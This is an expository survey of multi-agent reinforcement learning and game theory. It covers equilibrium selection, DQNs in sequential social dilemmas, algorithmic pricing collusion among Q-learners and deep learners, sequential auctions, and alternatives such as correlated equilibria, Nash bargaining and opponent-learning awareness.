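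Learning may also favour the worse equilibrium. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) trained two networks on a billion random matrix games and gave both the full payoff table each time. After training, the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating averaged about 1% of the payoff range in games with three actions per player, compared with 21% for random play. In almost all two-action games with several equilibria, the networks played the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Hunting hare earns 2.5 against such a partner and hunting stag earns 2, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, which pays each hunter half as much as hunting stag together.

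### Deep Q-networks in social dilemmas

The stag hunt is a social dilemma, a game in which mutual cooperation is best for the group but players have a reason not to cooperate. In a two-player matrix game, each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S and the defector receives T. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The stag hunt has only fear, the game of chicken has only greed, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

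In a sequential game, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that an agent must learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies how independent DQNs learn such patterns in two grid-world games with 1,000-step episodes.

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a set time. A player can also fire a beam at the other. Two hits remove the other player for a set time, which earns nothing directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there.

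Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, then trained agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. In Wolfpack, a larger team bonus and a larger radius led to more joint captures.

Leibo and colleagues reduced each game to a two-by-two table to compare it with classical dilemmas. For Gathering, they labelled agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then sampled agents from both groups, had them play each other in every combination, and entered the average rewards in the table. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three types, depending on the settings.

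The tables hide an important difference between the games, which appeared when Leibo and colleagues changed the learners:

| Change to the DQN | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger replay memory | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

They explain the last row by arguing that a larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn. In Gathering, aggression is harder because an agent has to aim at a moving opponent, whereas it can collect apples while largely ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because the wolves have to coordinate. The same learners can therefore reach opposite outcomes in two games with the same payoff table.

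These results are good evidence of what independent DQNs tend to do, which was the study's stated aim, but weak evidence about equilibria, because each table compares only two kinds of strategy. Even if mutual defection is an equilibrium of the table, a third strategy, such as dodging the beam and collecting apples, might get more reward in the full game.

### Q-learners that set prices

Pricing games allow a stricter test, since many are small enough for researchers to compute an exact best response. Firms selling similar products would earn more if they all charged high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Economists want to know whether pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

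Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two Q-learners that take turns setting a price. There are seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. The cheaper firm sells 1 − p units at price p, and the firms share the sales if their prices are equal. Costs are zero. Each firm sees only its rival's current price, and each price stays in force for two periods. The learning target therefore adds up two periods of profit before using an existing estimate:

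target = r₁ + 0.95 r₂ + 0.95² max Q

If both firms charge ½, the monopoly price, each earns 0.125 per period. If one firm cuts its price to 1/3 while its rival stays at ½, it earns 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.222, a gain of 0.097. But if the rival then undercuts it, the firm loses all its sales in the next period, which costs it 0.95 × 0.125 ≈ 0.119. This loss exceeds the gain, so even a brief punishment makes the cut unprofitable.

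To check for equilibrium, Klein froze one firm's strategy and computed the other's exact best response by repeating the Q-learning update over every combination of prices until the values settled. After 500,000 periods of learning, both firms were playing best responses at a price above the competitive level in 667 of 1,000 runs. In 241 of these, they charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one firm in these runs to cut its price, a price war followed. The firm that cut its price lost money overall, and prices returned to the monopoly level within a few periods.

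With 24 price steps instead of six, almost none of the runs ended in equilibrium. The firms gradually undercut each other until one raised its price sharply and the cycle restarted. The same firm raised its price each time and lost sales by doing so. Its rival was usually playing a best response, but it was not. Average profits still stayed above the competitive level. High prices in this larger game were therefore usually the result of a failure to learn, whereas in the six-step game they were usually an equilibrium.

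### What a forced deviation can miss

In a better-known 2020 pricing study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, both firms set prices at the same time. Each firm chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, which gives each firm 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. When one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut its price, and then both returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as learned punishment.

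Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the one-shot Nash price to the monopoly price. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, in line with the original study. But when they froze one agent and computed the other's exact best response, switching to that response raised the other agent's discounted profits by an average of 17.5%. Both agents were playing best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

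The two results are compatible because the standard test forces a single price cut and then returns the agent to its old strategy, whereas a better plan can keep deviating and exploit the rival's reactions. For example, the rival may respond badly to a pair of past prices that it rarely saw in training, and a series of price changes can steer play to that pair even if the first change loses money.

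Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that the "punishment" didn't depend on what the other firm had done. When they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival usually cut its price, just as it did after an undercut. Once learning stopped and both agents played greedily, each state always led to the same next state, so play had to repeat eventually. In 89% of pairs, all 225 states led to a single repeating pattern, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

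Pairing agents from different training runs lowered the price index from 0.669 to 0.134, where 0 is the one-shot Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Such a fall could also occur if each pair had learned a different equilibrium, but the best-response calculation rules that out for nearly every pair.

Short training doesn't fully explain the failure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and a best response still gained 10.4%. A more likely cause is that exploration fades as prices settle, so the agents stop gathering the experience that would correct their other Q-values. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learners with enough random exploration showed no collusion. It also reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

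However, firms might not choose that much exploration. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) analyses a game in which two players each choose their Q-learner's exploration rate and receive its long-run average payoff. In every equilibrium of this larger game, both players earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A player's choice of learning algorithm can therefore be a best response even if the strategy it learns is a poor response to the rival's strategy.

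### Deep learners in pricing games

DQNs often set lower prices than tabular Q-learners. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) compared pairs of identical learners in three markets. The figures below are approximate profits on a scale where 0 is the one-shot Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

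| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products differ slightly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The deep learners trained for 100,000 steps and the tabular ones for a million, so the comparison isn't exact. Deng and colleagues also trained a new DQN against a frozen tabular agent in the first market. The tabular agent kept its price at about 1.8, while the DQN settled at about 1.6 and usually earned more than the monopoly profit. The DQN was in effect exploiting the tabular agent, which supports the finding that tabular agents' high prices are not best responses.

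Other studies found more collusion among deep learners. A 2021 review, *Algorithmic collusion*, describes a version of DQN that learned faster than tabular Q-learning to keep prices high, but ended with lower profits. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) reports that both DQN and PPO agents learned to collude when they had limited stock to sell.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that learns action values and a separate randomised strategy, and can choose any price in a range. After 50,000 periods, profits were about 30% of the way from the one-shot Nash level to the monopoly level, ranging from 10% to 60% across runs. Frick then forced each agent to make the most profitable immediate price cut. In the 36% of cases where the cut was unprofitable, the rival briefly cut its own price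 before both prices gradually recovered. When the cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

These small gains suggest that the agents were closer to equilibrium than the tabular learners, but the test again covers only a few of the possible plans. Frick partly addressed this by repeating the cut for five periods, and 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable stayed unprofitable, though most plans remained untested. Passing the test also does not by itself show that the agents punish deviations, since 41% of deviations were unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. In the same market, PPO reached more than 80% of the possible extra profit within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Deng and colleagues' PPO agents earned almost none of it in a closely related market, so results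 from one implementation may not carry over to another.

Learned exploiters would be a better test, because they can deviate over many periods. But even if none of them gained much, we would still know little about which price to expect. In repeated games, patient players can support a wide range of outcomes by punishing deviations, a result known as the folk theorem. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) extends it to independent Q-learners that remember enough past rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, average payoffs near (3, 3), (1.1, 1.1) or (2, 3.2) can all come from equilibria in which any deviation lowers the deviator's average payoff. If the Q-learners start close enough to the Q-values of such an equilibrium and take small enough steps, they stay with it with high probability. This result doesn't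 predict which equilibrium they will reach from an ordinary starting point.

### Auctions and contests

Self-play does better in some economic games with several stages. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) applied PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, to auctions that sell several items in sequence, contests that eliminate players in rounds, and markets in which one firm sets its price before the others.

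In a textbook example of what the agents have to learn, three bidders each want one item, and each has a private value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two identical items are auctioned one after the other, and the highest bidder in each auction wins and pays their own bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone bids a third of their value in the first auction, and the two remaining bidders bid half of theirs in the second. Bidders offer a smaller share of their value in the first auction because the rival with the highest value will win it and leave.

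Pieroth and colleagues began with simple models that have a known equilibrium of this kind and report that self-play converged to it. They then moved to models without known solutions, such as those with correlated values or bidders who dislike risk. To check the learned strategies, they wrote a verifier that divides the possible observations and bids into a grid, simulates games and searches for the best deviation across all stages. Unlike a learned exploiter, the verifier comes with a proof that its error shrinks with a finer grid and more simulated games, provided that small changes in what a bidder observes lead to only small changes in the bid.

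Several features may explain why learning works better here than in the pricing games. First, private values make payoffs change smoothly. Consider a single auction with one rival who bids half of a uniformly drawn value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids b (up to ½) wins with probability 2b, so the expected payoff is 2b(0.8 − b). This peaks at 0.32 when b = 0.4, and a bid of 0.35 still earns 0.315. A learner can approach the best bid in small steps, whereas in Klein's market a slightly lower price wins every customer.

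Agents with random values also needn't randomise their bids, because rivals can't predict a bid without knowing the value behind it. New values in each game expose the agents to many different situations during training. The games end after a few stages, which leaves much less room for the indefinitely repeated rewards and punishments that the folk theorem relies on. Nobody has yet separated these effects. Researchers could add private costs to a pricing game, or repeat an auction indefinitely among the same bidders, and see whether the distance from equilibrium changes.

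Despite this success, the problem of choosing between equilibria remains. In the sequential auctions, Pieroth and colleagues also found new equilibria in which identical bidders use different strategies. Bidders from separate training runs might therefore be badly matched even if every run found an equilibrium. These results also aren't direct evidence for DQNs, because both algorithms were policy-gradient methods and an ordinary DQN can only choose from a finite list of bids.

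### Other targets

Outside two-player zero-sum games, Nash equilibrium is still a useful test of whether any player can gain by deviating alone. It is a poor target on its own because it does not determine how much the players earn or whether their strategies will work with new partners. Finding an equilibrium can also be computationally intractable. Researchers have proposed three main alternatives.

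Agents can aim for a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player. In a game of chicken with R = 3, P = 0, S = 1 and T = 4, each player in the fair Nash equilibrium cooperates half the time and averages 2. A mediator can raise this average by choosing with equal probability among three outcomes: both players cooperate, only the first cooperates, or only the second cooperates. The mediator then privately tells each player what to do. A player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, and gets 4 instead of 3 by obeying. A player told to cooperate faces a cooperator half the time, and expects 2 whether they obey or not. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each averages (3 + 1 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.67.

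Luke Marris and colleagues built correlated equilibria into PSRO in 2021. Their method chooses a joint distribution over the trained agents instead of a separate mixture for each player. It assumes that the players will have a common signal when they play, which is reasonable for a team of robots but less so for competing firms. There are usually many correlated equilibria, so the designer needs a rule for choosing one, such as picking the one with the highest total payoff. The method would be useful if agents earned more with the signal than without it, and if newly trained exploiters couldn't gain by ignoring their recommendations.

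Another option is to choose the mixture by a bargaining rule. John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without an agreement. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change the outcome, whereas it could if the rule maximised the sum. In the stag hunt, with a disagreement payoff of 2 each, the solution is for both to hunt stag. Zun Li, Marc Lanctot and colleagues used this rule in PSRO in 2023 to train agents for a negotiation game, and tested some of them with human partners.

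A bargaining solution need not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with a disagreement payoff of 1 each, the rule selects mutual cooperation, although each player could then gain 1 by defecting. The approach therefore assumes that something enforces the agreement or that players can punish a breach in later moves. d₁ and d₂ must also be chosen carefully, because a player with a better fallback gets a better deal. The most informative test would pair the agents with people and with agents from other runs, and measure both the total payoff and how much an opponent trained to exploit the agents could take from them.

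A third option is for agents to model how others learn. Independent DQNs like those of Leibo and colleagues ignore how their own behaviour shapes what the other player learns. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which the first agent improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two strategies, V₁ and V₂ are the expected payoffs, and the added term is the other agent's predicted next learning step.

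This makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma that the agents play only once. With the payoffs above, defecting earns the other agent 1 more than cooperating whatever the first agent does, so the first agent can't change which action the other learns to prefer. In a repeated game, the first agent can make its cooperation depend on whether the other cooperated earlier, which gives the other a reason to learn to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that two such agents learned strategies resembling tit-for-tat, while ordinary independent learners mostly defected.

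LOLA assumes that the agent knows or can estimate the other's payoffs, parameters and learning rate. If both agents use it, each wrongly models the other as an ordinary learner. LOLA also needs strategies that change smoothly with their parameters, so it suits softmax or policy-gradient agents better than a greedy DQN. Researchers could test whether modelling others' learning helps in general by pairing LOLA agents with partners that use different algorithms, learning rates and replay memories, then freezing the LOLA agents and training other agents to exploit them. Cooperation that survived both tests would be less likely to depend on the particular partner used in training.
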